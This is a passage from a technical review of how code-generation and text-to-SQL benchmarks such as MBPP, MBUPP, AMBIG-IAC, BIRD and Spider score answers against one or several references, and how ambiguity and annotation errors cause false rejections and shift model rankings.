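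Other researchers score corrections without references. The survey *Chinese Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) describes a method that has a language model edit the system's answer again and gives a higher score the less the model changes. Ye and colleagues object that such measures in effect use one correction system to grade another.

### What carries over to programs

Many of the 1,351 corrections differ only in wording. Programs can also differ only in how they are written, like the loop and the dictionary program for removing duplicates. Running the code removes these differences, so only the number of different behaviours matters. Nandan and Kumar's count of 2 to 16 interpretations for short exercises suggests that this number is far smaller than 1,351.

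The number of interpretations grows quickly with the number of open choices, however. Three independent choices with two options each make eight interpretations, and ten make 1,024, which is close to the estimate for grammar. If 80% of people prefer the same option in each of three such choices, the most common interpretation accounts for only 51% of people (0.8³). Expected coverage is 31% with one random reference, 49% with two, 59% with three and 83% with ten. Ten references therefore do much better here than 20 do in grammar correction, where coverage is 50%, but a single reference would still reject over two thirds of valid programs if the tests checked all three choices.

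Most of the program benchmarks in the table below have one reference per task. The entries for MBPP+ and HumanEval+, two collections of short Python exercises, come from *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026). *AMBIG-IAC* (Yang, Gruizenga and colleagues, 2026) introduces a cloud infrastructure benchmark of the same name.

| Benchmark | Size | References per task | Source |
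|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 378 tasks | 1 program, with tests | Richter and Papadakis |
| HumanEval+ | 164 tasks | 1 program, with tests | Richter and Papadakis |
| AMBIG-IAC | 300 tasks | 1 configuration | Yang, Gruizenga and colleagues |
| NL2Bash | 8,559 descriptions | 1 command for at least 91% of them | Lin and colleagues |
| NLC2CMD, requests from Tellina users | about 700 requests | several commands for most | Agarwal and colleagues |

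A single reference can still give good coverage if the tests don't exercise the point on which interpretations differ. Benchmark authors can also choose references deliberately instead of drawing them at random. In the example with three choices, eight deliberately different references would cover every interpretation, while ten random ones cover 83%. But writing those eight requires finding every interpretation first, which takes a lot of work, and each added reference makes it more likely that a wrong program will match one by accident.

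Program scoring also has a counterpart to CLEME's piecewise matching. If one test checks only what happens with an empty list and another checks only the order of the results, a scorer can accept either option on each test separately. With three two-way choices, the scorer then needs six accepted results instead of eight complete references. This fails if the choices affect the same output, or if some individually acceptable options make no sense together.

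### Whether comparisons survive a single reference

Yang, Gruizenga and colleagues defend the use of a single reference in AMBIG-IAC by arguing that the benchmark could still rank systems correctly even if every score is too low. Each task is to write a configuration for Terraform, a tool that sets up servers, databases and networks from a written description. A language model rewrote precise requests as vague ones, such as a complaint that the database is slow for users in other regions. Building the infrastructure for every answer would be slow and costly, so the benchmark compares each answer with one verified configuration.

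One score measures how many components and connections a design shares with the reference, so a different but valid design gets partial credit. Yang, Gruizenga and colleagues acknowledge that using a single reference still lowers scores for every method. They argue that "the relative comparison carries the signal" because all methods are scored with the same reference and procedure.

Systems are still ranked correctly if missing references cause the same proportion of each system's valid answers to be rejected. Suppose systems A and B give valid answers with probabilities v_A and v_B, and their valid answers match the reference with probabilities c_A and c_B. Their expected scores are then v_A · c_A and v_B · c_B. If c_A = c_B, the order is preserved but the gap shrinks. For example, if both are 46%, systems that give valid answers 80% and 70% of the time score 36.8% and 32.2%, so telling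 them apart takes more tasks.

If the systems favour different interpretations, their order can reverse as references are added. In the earlier example with shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, suppose A is valid 90% of the time and always follows the 30% interpretation, while B is valid 70% of the time and always follows the 60% one. With one random reference per task, A scores 27% and B 42%. With three, B still leads by 66% to 59%, and with four they are nearly tied. Once every task has references for both interpretations, A leads by 90% to 70%.

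Such one-sided systems are realistic, since Richter and Papadakis found that a model asked repeatedly for the same program often settles on a single interpretation, even when the instruction allows several. In question answering, adding references has reversed a ranking. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) compared languages on the Natural Questions benchmark and added acceptable phrasings to its reference answers. At three billion parameters, one model's lead of 1.22 points became a deficit of 0.59. The original references had put answers in Spanish at a disadvantage.

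In AMBIG-IAC, the defence is strongest for the main comparison, which is between methods of asking the user questions. The methods run on the same underlying model, so they probably make similar guesses about anything the questions leave open. A simulated user answers the questions from the reference configuration, so once an answer has settled a choice, departing from the reference on that point is a real error. With Claude Opus 4.6 and five questions, the proposed method scored 64.7% for structure and the best alternative scored 57.7%. Better questions are a plausible reason for the difference.

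Comparing the underlying models is riskier. With the same method and number of questions, GPT-4.1-mini scored 57.3%, about seven points below Claude Opus 4.6. The stronger model may build better configurations, but its choices may also be closer to those of the people who wrote the references. Yang, Gruizenga and colleagues resampled the 300 tasks to get confidence intervals for another model, but doing the same here could not separate these explanations, because every resample uses the same references. Adding a second valid configuration as a reference for some of the tasks would directly test whether the gap persists.

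## Python functions with a set of tests for each interpretation: MBUPP

In *One-to-many testing for code generation from (just) natural language*, Uniyal, Singh and colleagues (2024) built MBUPP from MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), a set of short Python functions that is one of the most popular code-generation benchmarks. MBUPP can store several sets of tests for each task, and a program succeeds if it passes every test in at least one set. They scored the same models with and without the added sets of tests.

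### What the MBPP descriptions leave open

*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021) introduced MBPP, a collection of 974 tasks that a beginner should be able to solve. Each task has a short description, a reference program and three tests. The tests are Python assertions such as `assert f(2) == 4`, which raises an error unless `f(2)` returns 4.

One description asks for a function "to find sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore using regex" (a regex is a search pattern for text). A programmer could reasonably write a validator that checks whether a string has this form, a filter that keeps only the strings in a list that have it, or an extractor that pulls the matching part out of a longer text. The MBPP tests accept only a validator that returns exactly "Found a match!" or "Not matched!", although the description mentions neither message. The tests don't check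 whether the program uses a regex.

An extractor could also find a match in a string that the validator must reject. One test requires "Not matched!" for `Aaab_abbbc` because the string begins with a capital letter. An extractor could skip the capital and return `aab_abbbc`, which is a sequence of the requested kind.

MBPP avoids most of these problems by showing the model the tests, which then act as part of the instruction. In the 2021 experiments, a model solved 43.2% of the tasks when its prompt gave only the description and the function's name, and between 55% and 59% when the prompt also included tests. The MBPP researchers also edited 426 tasks to make the descriptions less ambiguous. Showing the tests is still common. For example, *CHORD* (2026), a study of how to detect false or unsupported model output, includes the tests in its MBPP prompts and instructs the model to write code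 that passes them.

However, people who ask for a small program rarely supply tests, so the model has to guess which form to use. Yang and colleagues note, in a comparison that includes MBPP, that most benchmarks still assume one intended interpretation per task. Even *When Prompts Go Wrong* (2025), which makes MBPP descriptions ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, scores programs with the original tests, so some of the failures it records could be interpretation mismatches.

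### How MBUPP scores a program

In MBUPP the model receives only a description. The scorer renames the function in the model's program to `f`, so its name doesn't matter, and runs it against each assertion set. For the task of converting a binary number to decimal, there are three:

| Assertion set | Example |
|---|---|
| number to number | `f(100) == 4` |
| text to number | `f("100") == 4` |
| number to text | `f(100) == "4"` |

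Suppose the model's function returns `int(b, 2)`, Python's built-in conversion from binary. This works only if `b` is text, so the function stops with an error on the first and third sets. It passes the second set, so the task counts as solved. The function would have failed if the task had only the first set.

Each assertion set plays the part of a reference in best-match scoring. If y is the model's program, the score is

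score(y) = max over f in y and A in 𝒜 of s(f, A)

where f is any function that the program defines, 𝒜 is the collection of assertion sets for the task, and s(f, A) is 1 if f passes every test in A and 0 otherwise. A function cannot pass by mixing forms, for example by returning a number for one test and text for the next.

The score is the maximum over functions because models often divide the work between a main function and helpers, and the scorer can't identify which is the main one. This can be too lenient. If a helper computes the right answer and the main function then spoils it in a last step, the program still passes because the helper does, although a user who called the main function would get a wrong result.

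### Where the assertion sets came from

Uniyal and colleagues rewrote descriptions to try to remove ambiguity about what the function should compute. Where a description left open the form of the inputs and outputs, they kept that ambiguity and added assertion sets.

The researchers first corrected each description and deleted instructions that the tests don't check, such as "using regex". GPT-4-turbo (2023) then wrote three paraphrases. One was direct. For another, the model listed the task's parts, such as the input type, the output type and the edge cases, and wrote a new description from the list. For the third, it also reworded each part separately before writing the description. The researchers voted on the best version. A paraphrase can change the meaning. For a task about words at the start of a string, one candidate "matches the word", which could describe a function that extracts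 the word, while another "checks for the presence of a word", which describes a function that only tests whether one is there.

To find the assertion sets, the researchers had a model write several programs for each task and ran them against the existing tests. They read the programs that failed and picked out those that did what the description asked but took or returned values in another form. They added an assertion set for each such form. If they suspected that a change, such as returning a tuple instead of a list, would also matter in other tasks, they searched automatically for those tasks and checked whether they needed a new set too.

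The worked example in MBUPP is a request for a function to detect non-prime numbers. The original tests give the function one number and expect true or false. GPT-4-turbo wrote a filter that takes a list and returns the non-primes in it, so the researchers added a set of tests for filters and looked for other tasks with true-or-false tests. As printed in the paper, the new tests are the wrong way round. They require `f([2]) == [2]` and `f([35]) == []`, which keeps 2, a prime, and drops 35, a non-prime. GPT-4-turbo's filter would fail these tests, and a program that returned primes would pass. This may only be a slip in the paper, but it shows how easily a hand-written set of tests can add a false acceptance without removing the false rejection.

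Many of the changes recur across tasks. Here are three of them.

| Change | Original test | Added test |
|---|---|---|
| The arguments come in another order | `f(a, b) == a - b` | `f(b, a) == a - b` |
| A filter replaces a validator | `f(a) == True` | `f([a]) == [a]` |
| The result includes the count behind it | `f([9, 9, 7]) == 9` | `f([9, 9, 7]) == (9, 2)` |

In the last row, the task is to find the most frequent number, and the added test accepts a function that also reports that 9 occurs twice. This is harmless for most purposes. Changing the order of the arguments is riskier, and is safe only where the description leaves the order open. If a description asks for the first number minus the second, a program that subtracts the wrong way round passes the added test, because swapping the arguments gives the same output as subtracting wrongly.

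Other changes were specific to one task. For a function that splits a string at lowercase letters, the original test required `AbCd` to become `bC` and `d`. Uniyal and colleagues considered this an error and replaced that result with two acceptable ones, one that keeps all four letters as separate pieces and one that keeps only `A` and `C`.

Changes to the inputs and outputs can also combine, and each combination needs its own set of tests, so some tasks have as many as 16 updated sets.

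### Results with one set and with several

Uniyal and colleagues tested five models from 2023 and 2024, all long since surpassed by newer models. They sampled 25 programs per task from each model and counted a task as solved if any of the 25 passed. They tested the new descriptions and the new assertion sets both separately and together, so the results show how much each contributed. The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

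| Model | Original MBPP | New descriptions only | New assertion sets only | Both (MBUPP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.88 | 65.88 | 78.54 | 88.20 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 58.15 | 63.52 | 74.46 | 84.55 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 63.09 | 66.31 | 75.11 | 83.91 |
| Phi | 54.72 | 61.37 | 69.53 | 81.12 |
| Mistral | 41.42 | 47.00 | 54.94 | 63.95 |

The scores in the first column are lower than usual MBPP scores because the models did not see the tests. All the percentages correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 466, so MBUPP seems to cover a little under half of MBPP.

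The new assertion sets contributed much more than the new descriptions. For GPT-4o, the sets alone added 15.66 points and the descriptions alone added 3.00. Together they added 25.32 points, more than the sum of the separate gains. The paper doesn't explain why, but one possible reason is that the researchers judged failing programs against the new descriptions, so the added sets fit the new descriptions better than they fit the old ones.

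Mistral's score rose by 22.53 percentage points and GPT-4o's by 25.32. Mistral's relative gain was larger (54% against 40%) because it started from a lower score. Uniyal and colleagues report that smaller models improved more, which is true only in relative terms.

The benefit of the new descriptions is uncertain. In an earlier draft, Uniyal and colleagues reported that the new descriptions lowered the scores of four of the five models when the original tests were kept. GPT-4o, for example, fell from 76% to 68%. They took this as a sign that the models had memorised the original wording from their training data. In the final version, all five scores rise, and they explain this by saying that the new wording describes the task better. Every score in the draft is a multiple of 2%, which suggests a sample of only 50 tasks, so a few tasks could have produced the earlier drop. The new assertion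 sets raise scores substantially in both versions, by 16 points for GPT-4o in the draft.

The order of the models also changed. With the original tests, GPT-3.5-turbo solved 23 more tasks than GPT-4-turbo, assuming 466 tasks in total, but on MBUPP it solved three fewer. The draft shows the same reversal. The single set of tests may have been unfair to GPT-4-turbo, but the new sets may also have been unusually favourable to it because of how the researchers found them.

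### Whose programs the sets fit

GPT-4-turbo wrote the paraphrases and at least some of the programs that the researchers inspected, and it was then one of the models tested. If a model often returned its results in a certain form, the researchers were likely to see that form and add a set of tests for it. If a valid form appeared in none of the inspected programs, the researchers would add it only if they thought of it themselves or carried over a change from another task.

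The other models' scores suggest that this advantage was limited. Phi gained 26.40 points, the same as GPT-4-turbo, and GPT-3.5-turbo gained 20.82, so the sets also suit programs by other models. Uniyal and colleagues also argue that the sets capture the acceptable answers, because GPT-4-turbo's remaining failures were mainly due to mistakes in logic or missing knowledge. But this is weak evidence if the sets were themselves built from GPT-4-turbo's failures. A better test would be to read the failed programs of a model that was not used to build the sets. Another would be to have programmers write solutions from the descriptions alone and count how many of the correct ones pass.

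Inspecting more samples from one model does not always reveal other interpretations. Richter and Papadakis give an MBPP task that asks for the maximum value in a list of mixed types. On every attempt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a program that returns the largest number, whole or decimal, but the tests require the largest integer. Someone who read only these programs would miss the integer interpretation and a third one, in which the function compares everything as text.

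### What it means to solve a task

Like the NLC2CMD score, the headline result takes the maximum over both the references and the model's answers, here 25 per task. It is therefore a poor measure of how well a model does with a single attempt. A model that produces an acceptable program on one attempt in 20 has a 72% chance (1 − 0.95²⁵) of solving the task under this rule, assuming the attempts are independent.

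The MBPP researchers had also counted a task as solved if any sample passed, because their prompt included the tests. A user could run the samples against those tests and keep one that passed. But an MBUPP user has only a description and no way to pick the right program out of 25. Uniyal and colleagues don't report how often a single attempt succeeds, which would be more useful here.

Temperature controls how much a model's answers vary between attempts. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.8 increased GPT-4-turbo's MBUPP score from 80.04% to 87.34%. Uniyal and colleagues attribute this to the new assertion sets, which accept more varied programs. But the score on the original MBPP rose even more, from 52.36% to 62.02%. When 25 attempts vary more, at least one is more likely to have the single form that the original tests accept, so sampling can partly make up for missing references.

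A user may also have one form in mind. If other code calls the binary converter with the number 100, a function that accepts only text will crash, yet MBUPP counts it as correct. Uniyal and colleagues limit the benchmark to users who do not care about such details, for example whether word counts arrive as a dictionary or a list of pairs. This assumption is fair for someone who reads the code and can adapt the call, but not for a function that has to work with existing software, where the surrounding code fixes the form even if the request does not mention it.

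For users who do care about the form, the draft sketches a companion benchmark, MBOPP, whose descriptions would specify it. Only the original tests would count. For instance, a request to find similar elements in two lists of tuples would add that the function must return a tuple. The final paper leaves MBOPP for future work. Scoring the same models on both benchmarks would show whether they score low on one set of tests because they cannot solve the task or because the description leaves the form open.

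### The camel-case example

Even with several assertion sets, some failures may be interpretation mismatches. Uniyal and colleagues give an example of what they call a knowledge error, in which the description is complete but requires specific knowledge. The task is to convert a string from snake case, which joins lowercase words with underscores (`python_program`), to camel case, which drops the underscores and marks word boundaries with capitals. GPT-4-turbo's program returned `pythonProgram`, which the researchers counted as wrong because the answer should have been `PythonProgram`.

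Programmers use "camel case" for both forms. The researchers' usage matches Python's official style guide, which lists CamelCase as another name for the style that capitalizes the first letter of every word and calls the other style mixedCase. Microsoft's *Capitalization Conventions* instead use "camel casing" for the form with a lowercase first word, as in `propertyDescriptor`, and "Pascal casing" for the form with an initial capital. Uniyal and colleagues work at Microsoft, so the model followed their own employer's convention.

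Teachers who set this exercise also disagree. In Hackbright Academy's Python exercise *Snake Case to Camel Case*, the correct output is `hiBalloonicorn`, with a lowercase first letter. In MathWorks' *snake case to camelcase convention*, it is `MyFunctionName`. Both exercises include an example that shows readers which form to produce, but the MBUPP description has none.

Python's style guide doesn't settle which form is correct, because the task is to transform a string and the description doesn't say where the resulting name will be used. The Hackbright exercise shows that Python programmers can mean the lowercase form. Under the audit rules in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), a task is at fault if two competent developers could reasonably disagree about what it requires and the tests accept only one interpretation. By that standard, `pythonProgram`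 is an interpretation mismatch, not a model error.

The procedure for adding assertion sets was likely to miss this case because it looked for programs that did the right thing but took or returned values in an unexpected form. Here both versions take and return a string, and only the content differs, so the other version looks wrong to someone who knows one meaning of camel case. MBUPP could have used either of its remedies here, adding a second assertion set for the lowercase form or specifying in the description that every word starts with a capital.

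In the other examples of failures, it varies how clearly the model was at fault. A Woodall number has a standard definition, n · 2ⁿ − 1, so a program that gets it wrong has made a real error. "Smart number" is not a standard mathematical term, and the task description doesn't define it. In an example of a logical error, the model's formula for the nth rectangular number supposedly lacks a division by 2, but the usual formula is n(n + 1), and dividing that by 2 gives the triangular numbers. GPT-4-turbo failed about 72 of the 466 tasks. The paper doesn't report how many of these fall under each label, so readers can't tell how many of the programs were correct under another reasonable interpretation.

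## Database questions scored against one reference query: BIRD and Spider

Researchers have examined recorded failures more closely in text-to-SQL, the task of turning a plain-language question into a database query. A relational database keeps its data in tables. A table of films, for example, has a row for each film and columns for properties such as price. SQL is the standard language for retrieving and calculating with such data. People use text-to-SQL systems to get figures without writing SQL, and many never read the query behind a figure.

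The best-known benchmarks are Spider (2018), with questions on more than 200 databases, and BIRD (2023), whose databases are larger and messier. Many BIRD questions come with background notes, such as a definition of "high cholesterol". Researchers usually test on BIRD's development set of 1,534 questions or on Mini-Dev, a selection of 500. *Spider 2.0* (2024) introduced harder tasks on databases from business applications. One version, Spider 2.0-Snow, has 547 tasks, all on the database service Snowflake.

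### Comparing results instead of queries

Each question comes with a reference query. The scorer runs the model's query and the reference on the same database and accepts the answer if the results agree. The share of accepted answers is called execution accuracy, which *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) describes as the dominant measure in the field. Like any comparison with a single reference, it allows only one interpretation of each question.

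Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, give the example of a request for "the average rental price per day". If one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days, the daily prices are $3 and $1, which average $2.00. The request could also mean the average price, $6, divided by the average rental period, four days, which is $1.50. In SQL, the first calculation is `AVG(price / days)`, which gives each film equal weight, and the second is `AVG(price) / AVG(days)`, which gives each rental day equal weight.

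If the reference averages the daily prices, an answer of $1.50 fails, although the request fits both calculations. The two calculations give different results for every film rating in the film-rental database that comes with Spider. BIRD has a similar question, "Which active district has the highest average score in Reading?" The database already stores an average score for each school, so the question could mean the district with the best single school or the district whose schools have the best average.

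As with shell commands, two different queries can return the same result by accident. *SpotIt* (2025) describes a BIRD question about a patient's date of birth where the reference query has a faulty filter. A model's query differs from the reference but returns the same date on BIRD's database, so the scorer accepts it.

### An audit of questions and references

In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) checked BIRD Mini-Dev and the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow tasks that have public reference queries for four types of error. A question can have more than one type, so the counts for each type add up to more than the totals.

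| Type of error | Example | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query does not match the question | The question excludes the limits of a range, but the query includes them | 77 | 37 |
| The query misreads the data or the structure of the database | The query counts a trading card once for each translation | 152 | 44 |
| The background knowledge is wrong | A note equates grades 1 through 12 with "K-12", which includes kindergarten | 28 | 9 |
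| The question is ambiguous or does not specify the output | "Doctor's diagnosis" could mean a column in either of two tables | 78 | 18 |
| At least one error | | 263 of 498 | 76 of 121 |

In the audit, an AI agent built on OpenAI's o3 (2025) first examined each question by running its own queries on the database, and wrote a report. Two of the four researchers then independently checked every question the agent had flagged, and all four discussed any disagreements. Finally, they searched for the same kinds of error in other questions about the same databases. For BIRD, they also included 161 flawed questions from an earlier audit by SQL experts at Arcwise.

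The resulting error rates are 52.8% for BIRD Mini-Dev, which has 498 unique questions, and 62.8% for the public part of Spider 2.0-Snow. The researchers confirmed 228 of the agent's 274 flags on BIRD. Errors that the agent missed may remain, because people did not check every unflagged question as closely. The Spider figure is for the queries as of August 2025, before the maintainers updated them that October.

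Other audits give different rates, partly because they count different things. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) counts only defects in reference queries and estimates that they affect 17.5% of 508 questions. One question asks which car model saves the most gasoline. The database stores mileage as text, so the reference query sorts it character by character and returns a Citroën. The model being scored converted the text to numbers and correctly returned a Mazda.

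In *GBV-SQL*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) reviewed Spider's development set after their system scored only 79.6% on it. They attributed 183 failures to flaws in the benchmark and 37 to the system. Without the flawed questions, the score rose to 96.5%. They were judging their own system, but two reviewers classified every question independently and also found 62 flaws among the questions the system had passed. Some flaws were in the data, such as stray spaces in the text of a flight database that cause many reference queries to fail.

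### The share due to ambiguity

Jin, Zhu and colleagues found ambiguity in 78 of the 498 BIRD questions (15.7%) and 18 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow tasks (14.9%). These make up 30% of the flawed BIRD questions and 24% of the flawed Spider 2.0-Snow tasks. Many of them may have other errors too, and the paper does not report how many are otherwise sound.

The counts still limit how many questions can have ambiguity as their only fault. On BIRD Mini-Dev, the other three types add up to 257, so they can account for at most 257 of the 263 flawed questions. At least 6 questions (1.2% of the benchmark) must therefore have ambiguity as their only fault, and at most 78 (15.7%) can. On Spider 2.0-Snow, the number could be anywhere from 0 to 18 tasks.

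One BIRD question shows how the types overlap. It asks which driver in the French Grand Prix had the slowest time in the third lap. The race has taken place many times, so the question could refer to one year or all of them, and it does not specify whether to return the driver's name or ID number. The reference query also sorts the lap times as text, a mistake that rewording the question would not fix.

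The ambiguity category also includes unstated requirements. In seven of the 18 Spider tasks, the reference query removes quotation marks from the output, and an answer fails unless it does the same. This requirement isn't in the instructions, and nobody could reasonably infer it from them. It differs from ambiguity because it doesn't give the question a second meaning.

The Spider 2.0 team had already revised 71 of the 121 questions in July 2025 to make their wording clearer. According to Jin, Zhu and colleagues, the revisions lowered the error rate only from 66.1% to 62.8% and introduced new errors in six tasks. One revised question asks for a percentage of motorcyclist deaths but gives a formula that divides deaths by collisions, which can exceed 100% if some collisions kill more than one person.

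### Sixteen systems on the corrected questions

To measure the effect on scores, Jin, Zhu and colleagues drew 100 questions at random from BIRD's development set and found that 48 needed correction. They changed the reference query for 41, the question for 19 and the background note for 17, often changing more than one of these for the same question. They also corrected a description of the database and added rows to the databases for six questions where a wrong query would otherwise have returned the right result. For the Grand Prix question, they added an invented lap of just over eleven minutes. A query that sorts times as text puts "11:00" before "2:00" and so misses the added lap.

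They then ran 16 publicly available systems, most of them built on models from 2024, on the original and corrected versions. Systems moved by up to nine places in either direction. MAC-SQL rose from 14th to 5th, while GSR fell from 4th to 13th although its score improved by two points. The rank correlation between the two versions, which is 1 for identical orders and near 0 for unrelated ones, was only 0.32. With 16 systems, a correlation of this size could easily arise by chance between unrelated rankings (p = 0.23).

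The original scores were so close together that a small change in score could move a system several places: a score of 64 ranked 6th and a score of 58 ranked 14th. An unusual sample is a less likely explanation for the large changes in rank, because the original ranking on the 100 questions had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set.

The researchers also scored the systems after making only some of the corrections. The table gives the average of the 16 scores at each stage, calculated from their results, and the scores of three systems as examples.

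| Version of the 100 questions | Average | CHESS | MAC-SQL | Contextual-SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.4 | 62 | 58 | 73 |
| Only the reference queries repaired by people | 70.4 | 80 | 70 | 69 |
| Questions, notes and database description corrected too | 71.8 | 83 | 75 | 74 |
| Rows added to the databases as well | 70.5 | 81 | 75 | 71 |

Repairing the reference queries raised the average by 8 points. Clearer questions and better notes added only 1.4, so wrong references lowered the average on this sample much more than unclear wording did. Wording had a larger effect on some individual systems. Clarifying it raised the scores of MAC-SQL and Contextual-SQL by five points each, and the ranking after repairing only the queries correlated at just 0.59 with the ranking after all corrections.

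CHESS moved from 7th place to a tie for 1st. The researchers looked at 12 questions where its score changed from wrong to right when only the reference query changed. In 11 of them, CHESS's earlier answer already matched the corrected reference, so it had been falsely rejected because the original reference was wrong.

### The exact-description test

Xu and colleagues started from models' failures instead. They wrote code that turns a reference query into a complete description in words, including which rows to use, how to combine the tables, which formula to apply, and how to handle missing values and ties. They gave four current models 100 BIRD questions, once in their original wording and once with each question replaced by its complete description. The models were Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, and GPT-6 Sol and the smaller Luna from OpenAI.

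The models answered 49% to 74% of the questions correctly as worded, and 96% to 100% when given the exact descriptions. They can therefore write nearly all of these queries when told what to calculate, and each model scored at least 22 points higher with the descriptions.

This difference is an upper limit on how much the wording lowers a model's score. It is larger than the effect of ambiguity alone because the exact description also names the columns and lists the steps, which helps a model that would have misread even a clear question. The description also specifies which columns to return, and Xu and colleagues found that allowing extra or reordered columns closes part of the gap.

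The description also passes on any mistakes in the reference. One BIRD question in Jin, Zhu and colleagues' audit asks what percentage of certain trading cards exist in French. The reference counts a card once for each language and gets 13%, but counting each card once gives 48%. An exact description of that query would lead a model to 13%, and the scorer would mark that answer correct. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models repeating errors in the reference.

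To find what caused the gap, Xu and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 assign one cause to each development question outside the 100 that a model answered correctly from the description but not from the original wording. The most frequent causes were the choice of output columns, phrases that the model matched to a different column or value, unstated requirements, and random variation between runs. In one request for schools in Riverside, for example, the name matches six schools by district, seven by city and sixty by county.

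A second labeller, GPT-6 Sol, received the same evidence and chose the same cause as Opus for only 53% of the questions. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.44. The most relevant disagreement was over open choices, which Opus found in 16 questions and GPT-6 Sol in 35. Even the higher count misses some cases, because when a model happens to choose the same interpretation as the reference, the scorer accepts its answer and the question isn't among the failures.

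### Conventions for ties and counts

Xu and colleagues therefore also examined the references. They looked for questions where neither the wording nor the background note settles a particular choice, and recorded which interpretation the reference follows. The main differences concerned ties and counts.

If two superheroes tie for tallest, a query that sorts by height and keeps the first row returns one of them arbitrarily, while a query that selects everyone with the maximum height returns both. For open questions about a highest or lowest value, the references written specifically for BIRD and Spider return one row in more than 90% of cases. But Spider also includes questions from older collections, and in two of these, Geo and Restaurants, the references return one row for only 21 of 247 such questions.

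The counting problem arises when a query combines two tables. If an account has made 40 transactions, joining the accounts to their transactions produces 40 rows for that account. `COUNT(*)` counts all 40, while `COUNT(DISTINCT account_id)` counts the account once. BIRD's references count the joined rows in most open questions of this kind. None of the 39 references count them in the Academic, IMDB and Yelp questions, which Spider includes from older collections.

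A model that always follows BIRD's conventions would therefore pass on BIRD and fail on many of the older questions, even when the wording is the same. Each group of authors also follows its own conventions in its training data, so a model that learns from those examples can score higher without understanding the questions any better. On several other choices, such as whether "between" includes the limits, every group of authors agrees in at least 91% of open questions.

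### Accepting both interpretations

An open choice affects the score only if it changes the result. For 664 open questions in BIRD's development set, Xu and colleagues edited the reference query to follow the other interpretation and ran both versions. The results differed for 156 questions, about a tenth of the full set. One question asks how many accounts in North Bohemia have made a transaction with a certain bank. The reference returns 2,260, but counting each account once gives 55.

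They then gave the four models 137 questions on which changing how the query handles ties, counts or joins alters the result. Two of the researchers judged both interpretations valid for 79 of them. On those 79, the models scored 25% against BIRD's reference alone and 57% when either interpretation counted as correct. Of the 236 answers that BIRD's scoring rejected, 99 matched the other interpretation.

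On 17 questions, all four models gave the other interpretation. Here are three of them.

| Question | Result of BIRD's reference | Result the models gave |
|---|---|---|
| "Who is the tallest superhero?" | 1 hero | 2 tied heroes |
| Which cards in the set Coldsnap have the highest converted mana cost? | 1 card | 12 tied cards |
| "How many of the banned cards are white border?" | 258 joined rows | 89 cards |

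The researchers selected these 79 questions because the choice matters there, so the 32-point increase does not apply to BIRD as a whole. The 99 additional correct answers are about 25 per model, or 1.6 percentage points on the full development set of 1,534 questions. This figure excludes other open choices, such as which column a phrase refers to. Xu and colleagues found that kind most often in the benchmarks' failures.

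The references in the 79 questions also may not all be reasonable interpretations. Jin, Zhu and colleagues treat a missing `DISTINCT` in a count as an annotation error, and that omission accounts for 5 of the 12 repaired references that helped CHESS. Xu and colleagues accept row counts as a second interpretation in some questions, but 258 is hard to defend as the number of banned cards if there are only 89 different ones. Another of the 17 questions asks how many people with a certain laboratory result are male, and BIRD's reference counts 1,924 laboratory records from 45 patients.

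Ties are a better example of ambiguity. "Who is the tallest superhero?" suggests that there is only one, and when two heroes tie, someone who wants a single name may be satisfied with either. The 99 rejected answers are valid whether BIRD's reference follows another reasonable interpretation or is wrong. The increase from 25% to 57% is therefore better evidence of false rejections than of ambiguity.

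### What several reference queries would repair

*NL2SQLBench* (Hou, Pei and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking answers against several acceptable queries instead of one. For ambiguous questions, this is best-match scoring with a result comparison in place of s, and it would prevent many false rejections. If the superhero question had one reference query that returned the single hero and another that returned the tied pair, either answer would pass.

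Spider 2.0, which originally had one reference query per task, has moved in this direction. *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* (2026) reports that as more teams submitted results, the maintainers discovered that many tasks have several valid queries with different correct results, and that they have kept updating the evaluation. Finding alternatives through submissions is practical, but it favours interpretations that existing systems produce, much as MBUPP's assertion sets depended on the programs its researchers inspected.

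Generating the alternatives automatically would cover more questions. For example, Xu and colleagues' edits can turn a query that returns one row into one that returns every tied row. But their reviewers accepted both interpretations for only 79 of the 137 questions, so adding every edited query to a benchmark without review would also have added many bad references.

Hou and colleagues propose several references mainly to deal with wrong reference queries, but adding references only partly solves that problem. One BIRD question asks for the foreign name of a trading card, but the reference query returns the name from the main card table instead of the table of foreign names. Adding the correct query would let correct answers pass, but wrong ones would still match the old reference, as with the faulty commands in NL2Bash. The benchmark's maintainers have to remove the faulty query, which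 requires recognising that it is wrong and not just a valid alternative.

Adding references is also a wasteful way to handle variation in output columns. For a question about which school in Contra Costa had the most test takers, Hou and colleagues list four columns that could identify the school. An answer might reasonably include any one or more of them, so covering every selection would take 15 references, even ignoring column order.

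It is more practical to change how the scorer compares results. One version of Spider 2.0 accepts an answer that contains every column of the reference result, even if it has others. With this rule, four references, one for each way of identifying the school, would cover all 15 selections. The rule does not help when an answer leaves out a column in the reference. For example, another BIRD question asks which user offered a bounty on a certain post, and the reference returns both the user's name and the post's title. An answer with only the name still fails unless the benchmark adds a reference without the title.

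Allowing extra columns can also handle some ambiguous questions without a second reference. *ARCS* (2026) uses the rule partly for this reason. If a question about revenue could mean gross or net revenue, a model can return both in one table and pass whichever one the reference contains. This would also work for the rental prices of $2.00 and $1.50, but not for the superheroes, because the two interpretations return different rows. A scorer that accepts either interpretation also gives the model no extra credit for reporting both, which benchmarks such as AMBROSIA test.

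## Database questions that must receive every interpretation: AMBROSIA and its successors

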